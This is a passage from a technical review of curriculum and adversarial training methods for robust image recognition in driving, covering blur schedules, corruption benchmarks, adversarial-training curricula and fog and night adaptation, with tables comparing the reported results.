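The study also reports that standard DINOv2 training on clean images reached 74.1% after 200 epochs and 80.3% after 500, using the same type of network as FastDINOv2 and apparently the same 100-class dataset. FastDINOv2, which starts with small images, reached 78.4% after 200 epochs, which is impressive for that length of training but still below the standard 500-epoch result.

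### Coarse shape or fine detail?

Raj and colleagues argue that blurring images early in training makes a network rely on broad structure, because fine detail isn't available yet. Lu and Thorat's team makes a similar argument for their wider set of changes. Zhang and colleagues measured the opposite tendency. Broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness are low-frequency content, while edges and texture are high-frequency. Noise mainly spoils high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones, so a network that does badly in noise but well in fog probably relies on fine detail.

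The results of two of the methods are close to mirror images:

| Corruption | Visual Acuity Curriculum, against standard training | Small images first, against the 250-epoch baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Better | 1.4 to 2.5 points worse |
| Defocus blur | Better | 1.8 points worse |
| Frost | Better | 1.7 points better |
| Brightness | Worse | 0.4 points better |
| Contrast | Worse | 3.8 points better |

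(A caption in the FastDINOv2 paper says that the curriculum causes a low-frequency bias, but the main text and the numbers both point to a high-frequency one.)

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their network comes to depend on fine detail because fine detail arrives in the final epochs. That would also explain much of the disagreement. The Visual Acuity Curriculum keeps blurring a fifth of its images until training ends, so the network never trains for long on sharp images alone. FastDINOv2 without noise patching uses only full-resolution crops for the last 50 epochs. If so, the bias depends on what the network sees late in training, and the early phase matters less than either research team assumes.

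The explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies differ in too many other ways. One trained convolutional networks with labels, and the other trained transformers without them. Shrinking an image also makes its objects smaller, which blurring doesn't. Training the same network with and without replay, and scoring it separately on each corruption, would do much to settle the question.

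The visual diet is harder to explain this way, since it also moves towards sharp images yet produces strong shape bias. Blur contributed little to that bias, which may be part of the explanation. Shape also isn't confined to low frequencies. A pedestrian's outline is a sharp edge, so a network can recognize people by their shape and still depend on fine detail. In FastDINOv2, maps of which pixels influenced the network's answers put more weight on object contours than the baseline's did. A network that relies on contours might score well on shape bias and still fail in heavy noise.

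### Can early blur do lasting harm?

There is an older argument against starting with blurred images at all. Kittens that have one eye covered during a critical period early in life can permanently lose sight in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in neural networks. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, and trained networks on these for varying numbers of epochs. They then trained every network for 160 more epochs on sharp images.

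If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. Blurring for 40 epochs did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and did little or no damage when it began later.

Other early disruptions were much less harmful than blur. Networks recovered from a phase of upside-down images or swapped labels, and even pure noise in place of images did less damage. Achille and colleagues reason that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that images contain no fine detail. The middle layers, which would normally process that detail, then stay underdeveloped.

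*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extends the finding to networks with two inputs. When one input was blurred early in training, the network never learned to combine the two properly, even though it was later trained on plenty of sharp pairs. Many driving systems combine several cameras or a camera and a laser scanner, so applying a blur curriculum to only one sensor could cause the same problem.

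Raj and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this theory, but they accept that it holds for clean accuracy, and their figures support it. Achille and colleagues found more damage in deeper networks, and the Visual Acuity Curriculum also raised clean error more in deeper networks, by 1.7 points for ResNet-18 and 3.8 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and by 2.1 points for ResNet-18 and 5.0 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. The remaining dispute is over whether a network can gain robustness in exchange for lower clean accuracy. Achille and colleagues did not test this, since they measured only clean accuracy.

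FastDINOv2 looks like a better counterexample, since it used small images for 150 of its 200 epochs and its clean accuracy hardly suffered. The severity of the degradation probably matters. FastDINOv2 halved the resolution, from 224 pixels to 112, while Achille and colleagues cut it to a quarter. When Zhang and colleagues started with 64-pixel images instead, a 3.5-fold reduction, clean accuracy was 70.6% instead of 78.4%. They also restarted the optimizer for the second stage, which may help a network to reorganize. Early loss of detail seems fairly safe when it is mild but can cause permanent damage when it is severe.

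### Do corruption scores predict robustness to real changes?

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed ImageNet-C to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. It can do so only if models that perform well on computer-generated corruptions also perform well under real changes in the world.

The largest test of this is discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several sets of unaltered photographs that differ from ImageNet in how people collected them. They first had to separate robustness from general quality. A model with 90% accuracy on the original test set and 76% on a shifted one beats a model with 80% and 75% on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points where the other lost 5. Taori and colleagues therefore define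 effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(clean accuracy),

where β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy typically reach.

By this standard, robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to real changes. Among models with some special training, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, was only 0.24. Performance on some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but training on blurred images didn't produce substantial effective robustness on the newly collected photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several kinds of real change, but the gains were small and it didn't always work.

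Starting DINOv2's training on small images added almost no effective robustness to corruption. The Visual Acuity Curriculum did better on this measure, because its accuracy on corrupted images rose while its clean accuracy fell. The robustness results for all three methods come from digitally altered images, so it is unknown whether they would hold on real photographs.

Laugros and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that robustness on ImageNet-C had an average correlation of 0.70 with robustness on five sets of naturally different images, and a better-balanced selection of corruptions raised this to 0.75. For ImageNetV2 the correlation was 0.86, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, without adjusting for how accurate each model was to begin with, which probably explains much of the difference.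 The models also varied widely in size and training data, and better models may lose less accuracy on every kind of test.

The evidence most relevant to driving is also favourable. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) took segmentation models trained on ordinary street scenes and compared their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on real fog, rain, snow and night. The scores correlated closely enough for the paper to call artificial corruptions a reliable proxy, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis and reaches the same conclusion. The correlations use overall scores, so part of the agreement may again come from some models being better at everything. A team can still use corruption scores to choose between finished models, but the correlation is weaker evidence that a method which raises one model's corruption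 score, perhaps by training on corruptions similar to those in the test, will help that model in real fog.

Corruption benchmarks have also been criticized as too harsh. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that ImageNet-C treats the damage in every image as completely new, even when the model has already processed many images with the same damage. A car in fog usually stays in it for a while, so a system that could adapt to the conditions might do better than its benchmark score suggests.

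## Tests under deliberate attack

Researchers have also tested curricula in which the attacks on a network grow stronger during training. Some early results showed very large gains in robustness, but much of that gain shrank or disappeared under better tests.

### How attacks work

An adversarial example is an image that a network gets wrong after changes too slight to alter the label a person would give it. The attack budget, ε, limits how much any pixel value may change. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

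Changes this small can do harm because they add up. Suppose a network multiplied each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and summed the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount raises the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02.

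Real networks are less simple, so attackers proceed in steps. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓL)],

where ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes with each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π pulls any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step and is a much weaker attack.

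Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still gets right when the tester attacks them. It is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the tester's failed.

### The minimum-maximum problem

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, replaces each training image with an attacked version of it. The goal is to find the weights θ that solve

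min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with no pixel of δᵢ larger than ε.

The attacker solves the inner maximum by looking for the most harmful change δᵢ to image i, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by looking for weights that do well despite such changes. The program attacks each batch and then takes a training step on the altered images.

An untrained network may learn badly from the strongest attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020; not the Zhang of the FastDINOv2 study) point out in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that a strong attack can push an image far over the boundary between two classes, among images of the other class. The network then has to fit two classes that are thoroughly mixed together. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) argue in *SAT* that large attack budgets also make the loss surface more jagged,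 so training gets stuck. A curriculum should smooth the surface early on, much as Bengio and colleagues had proposed for ordinary training.

The clearest evidence for this comes from tests on handwritten digits in which the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain adversarial training produced a network that gave the same answer to every image and was right 11.2% of the time. Sitawarin and colleagues changed the optimizer, learning rate and random seed, but could not get plain training to work at any limit of 0.35 or more. Three methods that gradually raised the attack strength reached robust accuracies of 54% to 66%. This setting is extreme, since a limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image a uniform grey. The result shows that training sometimes needs to start with weaker attacks, though a brief warm-up might work as well as a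 long curriculum.

### Curriculum Adversarial Training

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps. Training starts on unaltered images, then moves to PGD-1, PGD-2 and so on, up to PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. It moves to the next level whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs.

The network lost robustness to the attacks from earlier lessons as training moved on to stronger ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy against PGD-6 rose to almost 100% after lesson 7, then fell below 10% by lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed the weaker attacks back into each batch, which is similar to the replay rule in the Visual Acuity Curriculum. They also rounded every pixel to one of 16 levels before it entered the network. The levels are about 17/255 apart, so an attacker with a budget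 of 8/255 can shift a pixel by one level at most.

They tested every combination of these parts. The figures below are robust accuracies for ResNet-50, where an image counts as a failure if any of a range of attacks succeeded.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, rounded | SVHN | SVHN, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.4% | 46.3% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Rising strength | 41.1% | 62.8% | 0.0% | 62.4% |
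| All strengths mixed from the start | 38.7% | 39.9% | 32.7% | 72.7% |
| Rising strength, weaker attacks mixed back in | 2.9% | 65.9% | 0.4% | 75.7% |

The third row uses the same range of attacks with no schedule, which makes it close to the control that most curriculum studies lack. Without rounding, the full curriculum does far worse than this control on both datasets. With rounding, it does better than the control, by 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN. Cai and colleagues conclude that a curriculum is useful but works best with the other two parts.

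The high scores are doubtful, however. Because of rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. This problem, called gradient obfuscation, can make a network look robust when harmful changes exist but the attack can't find them. Cai and colleagues also used attacks built on a substitute network, which can avoid this problem, but Sitawarin and colleagues still found that the method suffers from it. If they are right, the one comparison that isolates the effect of training order favours the curriculum only where the scores are least reliable.

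### Measuring how strong an attack is

The number of steps is a crude measure, since ten steps may find a nearly optimal attack on one image and a poor one on another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring how much harm the attacker has left undone:

c(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x₀, g⟩,

where x₀ is the original image and g is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ. The first term is the rise in loss that the whole budget could buy if the gradient stayed constant, and the second is the part that the current change accounts for. Take an image of two pixels with a budget of 8 brightness levels and a gradient of (3, −1). The first term is 8 × (3 + 1) = 32. If the attacker has raised the first pixel by 8 and left the second alone, the second term is 24 and c is 8. Lowering the second pixel by 8 as well brings c to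 0, which means that the attack has converged.

Wang and colleagues then replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs of training, and the final network was more robust. Strong attacks are therefore unnecessary early in training and may do harm. But Wang and colleagues did not try placing the 20 weak epochs later or spreading them throughout training, so the test doesn't show that weak attacks have to come first.

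Their full method stops the attack on each image once c has fallen to a threshold, which shrinks over time:

cₜ = max(c_max − t × c_max/T′, 0).

For example, with c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50, and the attack runs at full strength from epoch 100 onwards. *Auto-ART* (2026) later used the same measure to test for gradient obfuscation, which the measure detected in 11 of 12 known cases.

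### Friendly Adversarial Training

Zhang and colleagues' method, Friendly Adversarial Training, stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to succeed, so the difficulty rises without a preset schedule. The network's current performance sets the difficulty, as in self-paced learning.

They compared it with the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a large network and figures published by Wang and colleagues. The C&W attack is named after Carlini and Wagner.

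| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

In this comparison, Cai and colleagues' method had no clear advantage over plain adversarial training. At the usual budget, friendly adversarial training improved clean accuracy by two points but barely improved robustness. The model in the last row is more robust than the plain baseline, but the baseline was trained with half the budget, so both the method and the budget differ.

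It is also debatable whether the friendly method is a curriculum. The attack stops early in every epoch, including the last, so training never uses the full-strength attack on images that the attacker can easily make the model misclassify. When Zhang and colleagues let the attack run longer after its first success, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps. The gain in clean accuracy could come from using milder attacks throughout, whatever their order. Stopping early also saves computing time, because each PGD step needs another pass through the network. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits curriculum methods with shorter training as well as better clean accuracy.

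### Which gains survived AutoAttack

AutoAttack, published in 2020, made it harder to report inflated scores. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) as two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so can expose gradient obfuscation. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models.

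Sitawarin and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare several schedules with their own, which first circulated in 2020. Its more successful version, P-SAT, stops the attack on an image once the gap

(highest probability for a wrong label) − (probability for the right label)

exceeds a limit λ. At λ = 0 the attack stops around the point where the network starts to get the image wrong, and at λ = 1 it runs in full. The limit rises from 0 to 1 during training, so unlike the friendly method, P-SAT ends on the real target. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

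| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | Wang and colleagues' schedule | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.67 / 45.19 | 81.83 / 42.97 | 83.99 / 44.54 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.18 / 49.72 | 86.72 / 45.38 | 86.84 / 50.75 |
| CIFAR-100, small | 51.76 / 21.93 | 54.65 / 20.85 | 57.90 / 22.93 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 60.77 / 24.54 | 54.71 / 20.35 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

Wang and colleagues' schedule was less robust than plain adversarial training in all four rows, partly because that baseline had improved. Plain adversarial training loses robustness if it runs too long. Sitawarin and colleagues stopped it in time, which they say makes it as good as many more complicated methods.

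The best-known P-SAT result, in the third row, is a gain of six points in clean accuracy and one point in robust accuracy. With the large network, P-SAT gained two points in clean accuracy and 0.02 points in robust accuracy, and with the small network on CIFAR-10 it lost robustness. A one-point gain is weak evidence, since plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three random seeds in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

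The gains were larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, at a budget of 16/255. P-SAT raised clean accuracy from 49.1% to 72.2% and robust accuracy from 28.0% to 31.3%. Wang and colleagues' schedule also beat plain training on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, P-SAT again improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

The gain in clean accuracy held up best under stronger testing, but even this may come from P-SAT's attacks being weaker on average than those in plain adversarial training, rather than from their order. A run with values of λ drawn from the same range in random order would show whether the rising schedule matters, but Sitawarin and colleagues don't report one.

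Customized Adversarial Training, a 2020 method also in their comparison, shows how misleading the older tests could be. It gives each image its own attack budget. On handwritten digits, it had 99.5% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy has risen a long way since these experiments. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed all 186 robust models in RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024. The leaders were:

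| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three use MeanSparse, which makes a network more robust after training has finished, so its benefit doesn't come from the order of training. RobustBench lists each model's architecture and use of extra data but not whether the attack strength rose during training, so its records don't show whether the underlying networks used a schedule. The schedules described above are not what distinguishes the leading models.

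Even the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model fails under attack on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The robust models were also less accurate on unattacked images than normally trained networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For a car that is rarely attacked, those extra mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of robustness.

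### Steering: training on the worst levels

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, applied the minimum-maximum idea to ordinary image damage. Their network predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They used nine kinds of damage (blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in six colour and brightness channels), each at several levels. In each training round, the program finds the level of each kind on which the network currently does worst, then trains the network on those nine sets together with the clean images. A final stage uses only clean images.

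This is closer to an anti-curriculum than to a curriculum, because the network always trains on whatever is hardest for it at the time. The study does include a useful baseline, which trains on all levels of all nine kinds merged. On one of the driving datasets, the average gains in steering accuracy over a network without such training were, in percentage points:

| Training | Clean images | One kind of damage | Several kinds at once | Unseen kinds |
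|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels merged | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Worst levels only | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Worst levels, with added frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

The frequency branch is an extra part of the network that processes the image as wave patterns. Without this branch, choosing the worst levels added almost six points when several kinds of damage occurred together, but made little difference otherwise. The final clean-image stage may explain some of that gain, since the merged baseline seems not to have had one. Most of the improvement on single kinds of damage came simply from training on damaged images.

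The abstract reports gains of up to 87% on mixed damage and 77% on unseen damage, which are the largest improvements on any single test set. On the dataset that produced them, the average gains were 62 points for mixed damage and 33 for unseen damage. The unseen snow, fog and frost were computer-generated, and no test involved an attacker who alters individual pixels. When Shen and colleagues applied the method to an object detector, average precision rose by about 3 to 5 points in most conditions.

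### INTACT: a curriculum for laser scans

In *INTACT*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) designed a curriculum for models that interpret laser scans, which consist of thousands of points in space. First, a teacher network trains on many small classification tasks under different kinds of noise, an approach called meta-learning. The trained teacher's gradients then give a saliency map of the points that most affect its output. Finally, a student network trains on scans with points deleted or displaced, especially the salient ones.

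The schedule starts by slightly disturbing up to 90% of the points and ends by disturbing about 50% of them more strongly. The later stages aren't obviously harder. The average squared displacement rises only if the noise level grows by more than about a third, and Darabi and colleagues don't report the starting noise level or the size of its increases.

The main results are for object tracking on KITTI, a set of recordings from German roads. The score, multiple object tracking accuracy, penalizes missed objects, false alarms and confused identities.

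| Training | Half the points deleted | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Perturbation curriculum alone | 70.2% | 65.8% |
| Full INTACT | 75.1% | 73.7% |

The abstract reports a 12.4% improvement under noise, but the increase from 52.5% to 73.7% is 21.2 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. It also reports a 9.6% improvement with deleted points, but that gain is 11.0 percentage points, or 17%.

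The paper has other errors. The text gives the improvement of one detector, SECOND, on noisy scans of buses as 38.6% to 69.8%, but the table gives it as 23.4% to 38.6%. SECOND's three scores for noisy KITTI scans are identical to another detector's scores on a different dataset with half the points deleted, which looks like a copying mistake. One of them, 20.7% for cyclists, makes the later rise to 66.2% look enormous. The tracking model, YOLOv8n, normally takes camera images, and the paper doesn't explain how it was adapted to laser points.

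Even if the tracking figures are right, they can't show that the schedule helped, because Darabi and colleagues include no run with the same perturbations in random order and none at a fixed strength. The 13-point gain from the curriculum alone under noise is the difference between a model trained on disturbed scans and one that apparently wasn't. According to the abstract, INTACT outperforms standard adversarial training, but the results tables contain no such baseline. The tables also contain no scores for INTACT models on undisturbed scans, so any loss of performance in normal driving is unknown.

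The tests used deleted points and random noise, the same two kinds of damage as in training. They included no attack optimized against the finished model. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) reports a harder test of an earlier curriculum based on a teacher's saliency maps. On CIFAR-10 photographs, robust accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.0% when the attack increased from 20 steps to 100.

### Does resisting attacks make a car safer?

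*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training by having networks drive a simulated car. The networks learned to predict road curvature from camera images recorded in summer and winter. Each then drove 400 runs, divided equally between summer, winter, autumn and night. Each network was trained with a fixed attack budget, from 0 to 8 brightness levels, so the study provides no direct evidence about schedules.

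Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained with larger attack budgets could drive safely, even in those familiar seasons. Adversarial training harmed larger networks and vision transformers less than it harmed the small baseline, but they still drove less safely than networks with standard training.

In a second task, recognizing hand gestures that control a robot, the trade-off was less uniform. A ResNet-50 scored 93.5% on new images and 2.3% under attack with standard training, and 68.6% and 77.0% with adversarial training at a budget of 4. The largest vision transformer did much better when Lechner and colleagues also disturbed its weights during training, scoring 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack on a separate set. Its 88.9% on new images was higher than the 85.9% it scored with standard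 training, but lower than the best small network's 94.1%.

The autumn and night runs are the most relevant test of whether adversarial training prepares a network for difficult conditions in general, because neither condition appeared in the training images. Adversarial training made driving in them worse, especially in autumn, and no adversarially trained network could handle them.

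## Tests on real fog and night driving images

Nearly all hand-labelled street scenes show clear daylight. Cityscapes, the standard dataset for segmenting street scenes, covers 50 cities in ordinary driving conditions. Mapillary Vistas, a set of 25,000 images, includes bad weather by design, but Dai and colleagues found only about ten foggy images in it. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) reports severe labelling errors in about 70% of the 345 labelled night images in BDD100K, another large driving dataset. The errors were often in dark regions where the labeller had mistaken sky for building.

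A team could instead clean up each image and pass it to a network trained on daytime scenes, but this usually makes matters worse. On dense fog, three fog-removal programs lowered a clear-weather network's mIoU from 34.6% to between 27.6% and 34.4%. On night images, four ways of brightening or restyling the picture lowered it from 28.5% to between 7.2% and 23.0%. (All scores from here on are mIoU in percent unless stated otherwise.)

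Unlabelled photographs of fog and darkness are much easier to get than labelled ones, since a car with a camera can collect thousands in a few drives. Both research teams used such photographs to adapt a daytime network in stages. The theory of gradual self-training predicts that the order of the stages should matter here.

### One adaptation step

The simplest staged version by Dai and colleagues works as follows:

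1. They take a network trained on clear Cityscapes images and train it further on the same scenes with light simulated fog (β = 0.005). The human labels still apply, because adding fog doesn't move any objects.
2. The adapted network labels 1,556 real photographs taken in light fog.
3. Training continues on equal numbers of these real photographs, with their pseudo-labels, and Cityscapes scenes with denser simulated fog (β = 0.01), with their human labels.

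A longer version repeats the last two steps with thicker fog each time. The quantity to minimize at each step is

(loss on synthetic images with human labels) + λ × (loss on real images with pseudo-labels),

where λ sets the weight of the real images.

Simulated fog has the right density and reliable labels, but it contains artefacts. Real light fog looks right, but its labels contain the network's own mistakes. The real photographs are also always one stage behind the synthetic ones, so the network never trains on real fog as dense as the fog in the test.

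Training a network on its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes. Dai and colleagues tried discarding low-confidence pseudo-labels, but this had no clear benefit. They think training stayed stable partly because the human labels on the synthetic images ruled out solutions with severe errors.

### Results in fog

The main test set is 40 photographs taken in dense fog, from the Foggy Zurich collection. A second set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images taken with other cameras, mostly in lighter fog.

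| Training | Foggy Zurich | Foggy Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| One stage, synthetic fog | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| One stage, real light fog | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Two stages, synthetic and real | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| Three stages, synthetic and real | 43.7 | 48.9 |
| Three stages, with densified real fog | 46.8 | 49.8 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that adapting in two stages works better than adapting in one. But each one-stage run used either synthetic or real images, while the two-stage runs used both, so the rise from 38.9 to 42.9 could come from combining the two kinds of data. Training length also differed, with about 4,000 steps for the synthetic one-stage run and 6,000 for the first of the two stages alone. No run in the study mixed both kinds of image from the first step and trained for as long as the two stages combined.

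The last row adds fog to the real photographs so that their density matches the target. The program mixes each photograph with the colour of the fog:

new image = r × old image + (1 − r) × fog colour,

where r is the new transmittance divided by the old one. Going from a transmittance of 80% to 60%, for example, gives r = 0.75. This treats the whole scene as if it were at one distance, which is crude. The useful part is that the pseudo-labels come from the original photograph. The network labels the easier version of a scene and then trains on the harder one. Densification added 3.1 points on Foggy Zurich with three stages but only 0.5 with two, and it's hard to know what to make of that difference on 40 images.

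Adaptation to fog also made the network worse in clear weather. On 40 clear images, the original network scored 67.2, the two-stage version 65.1 and the best fog version 59.6. The adaptation stages contained no clear images, so the network lost some of what it had learned. The same thing happened to networks when a blur schedule moved on to sharp images without replay. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognize fog and choose between the clear-weather and fog networks. On an even mixture of clear and foggy images, this combined system scored 62.2, compared with 58.1 for the fog network alone.

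### Twenty-seven people

The 40 test images from Foggy Zurich contain 27 people in total, including riders. Cityscapes has about ten times as many people per image. The low number is natural, since fewer people go out in dense fog, but the headline scores therefore barely measure how well models recognize pedestrians.

Even if a network found all 27 people, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%. Segmentation scores don't count the people found, and a few people close to the camera can dominate the score for the class because they fill the most pixels. "Person" is also only one of 19 classes in the average, so the whole gain from 34.6 to 46.8 could have come from roads, walls and vegetation, with no improvement on people. Dai and colleagues sometimes report a second average over 11 classes with plenty of examples, but it excludes "person".

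The test also excludes pixels that the labeller couldn't identify because of the fog. Failing to detect a pedestrian whom the fog completely hid from the labeller would therefore not count as a miss, even though such pedestrians are among those a driver would most want the system to find.

### Results at night

For the night study, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same routes through Zurich by day, at twilight and after dark. Their dataset, Dark Zurich, has 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night photographs for training, all unlabelled, and 151 labelled night photographs for testing.

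Adaptation takes two stages of 30,000 training steps each. In the first, a daytime network labels the real daytime photographs, then trains on them together with Cityscapes scenes restyled to look like twilight. In the second, the resulting network labels the real twilight photographs, then trains on them together with Cityscapes scenes restyled to look like night. The restyling program, CycleGAN, learns the look of night from the real night photographs.

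| Training | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|
| Daytime only | 28.5 |
| One stage, without twilight images | 33.6 |
| One stage, all data in mixed order | 34.0 |
| Two stages, in order of darkness | 38.2 |
| Two stages, with map guidance (older version) | 40.3 |
| Two stages, with map guidance (newer version) | 42.5 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence in any of the driving studies that the order of training images matters. The mixed run lasted 60,000 steps, the same as the two stages together, and included images of every level of darkness. Mixing in twilight images raised the score by 0.4 points, and presenting the images in order raised it by another 4.2.

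The mixed and staged runs may not have used exactly the same training images. Sakaridis and colleagues say only that the mixed run used all available data, whereas the staged run used real night photographs for restyling and never trained on them directly. They also report no repeat runs. When other researchers later repeated mixed-order adaptation with three random seeds, each method's scores varied by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the method. A difference of 4.2 points is therefore likely, but not certain, to be real.

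### Why order matters here

Staging the training changes the labels as well as the order of the images. In the staged run, a network already adapted to twilight labels the twilight photographs. The mixed run has no such network, so a daytime network presumably has to label everything, including scenes far darker than any it has trained on.

This also explains how the result can be compatible with Wu and colleagues' null result, since their images had the same labels in every order.

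Map guidance supports this explanation, because it improves the labels without changing the order of the data. For each twilight photograph, the program uses GPS to find a daytime photograph of the same place. It aligns the daytime network's predictions with the twilight view and averages them with the twilight network's predictions, weighting each by confidence. The daytime network's confidence is first multiplied by 0.6, or by 0.3 if the networks disagree about something that moves, such as a car. If the twilight network is 50% confident about a pixel and the daytime network 90%, the weights are normally 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the two count about equally. The better labels added 4.3 points, about as much as putting the data in order did.

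The daytime photograph can help correct labels for roads, buildings and sky, but it can't show the people who were crossing the street at dusk. An earlier version of the method scored 42.0 overall, with 53.5 on people, 32.1 on sky and zero on buses.

Training on all the images in mixed order with the staged run's pseudo-labels would show how much the sequence itself contributes. If the resulting model scored 38.2, the sequence would help only through the pseudo-labels it produces.

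### One step with better synthetic images

In the same study, Sakaridis and colleagues also adapted the daytime network in a single step, using only Cityscapes scenes restyled as night, with their human labels. The adapted network scored 40.2, two points more than the two-stage run without map guidance, which is some evidence against the curriculum.

If all these runs used the same synthetic images, as the study implies, the pseudo-labelled real photographs did more harm than good. Synthetic images alone gave a score of 40.2. Adding badly labelled real photographs lowered it to about 34, and ordering the data with a curriculum recovered most of the loss. The real photographs clearly helped only with the newer form of map guidance. On this reading, the curriculum limited the damage from bad labels, which is useful, but much less so than the rise from 34.0 to 38.2 suggests.

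The quality of the synthetic images mattered nearly as much as the order. CycleGAN trains on small crops by default, and single-step adaptation with the resulting images scored 37.1. Training CycleGAN on whole images, so that it learned how light changes across a scene, raised the score to 40.2.

### Staged methods since 2020

Most later work uses ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes with 400 training images and 500 test images for each condition. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoDA*, adapt a Cityscapes network to ACDC by starting with the daytime conditions and then moving to night. They tested the schedule on three existing adaptation methods, with three random seeds each. The average scores on ACDC's validation images were:

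| Method | Mixed order | Staged | Staged, then mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 56.3 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| HRDA | 64.6 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| MIC | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.0 |

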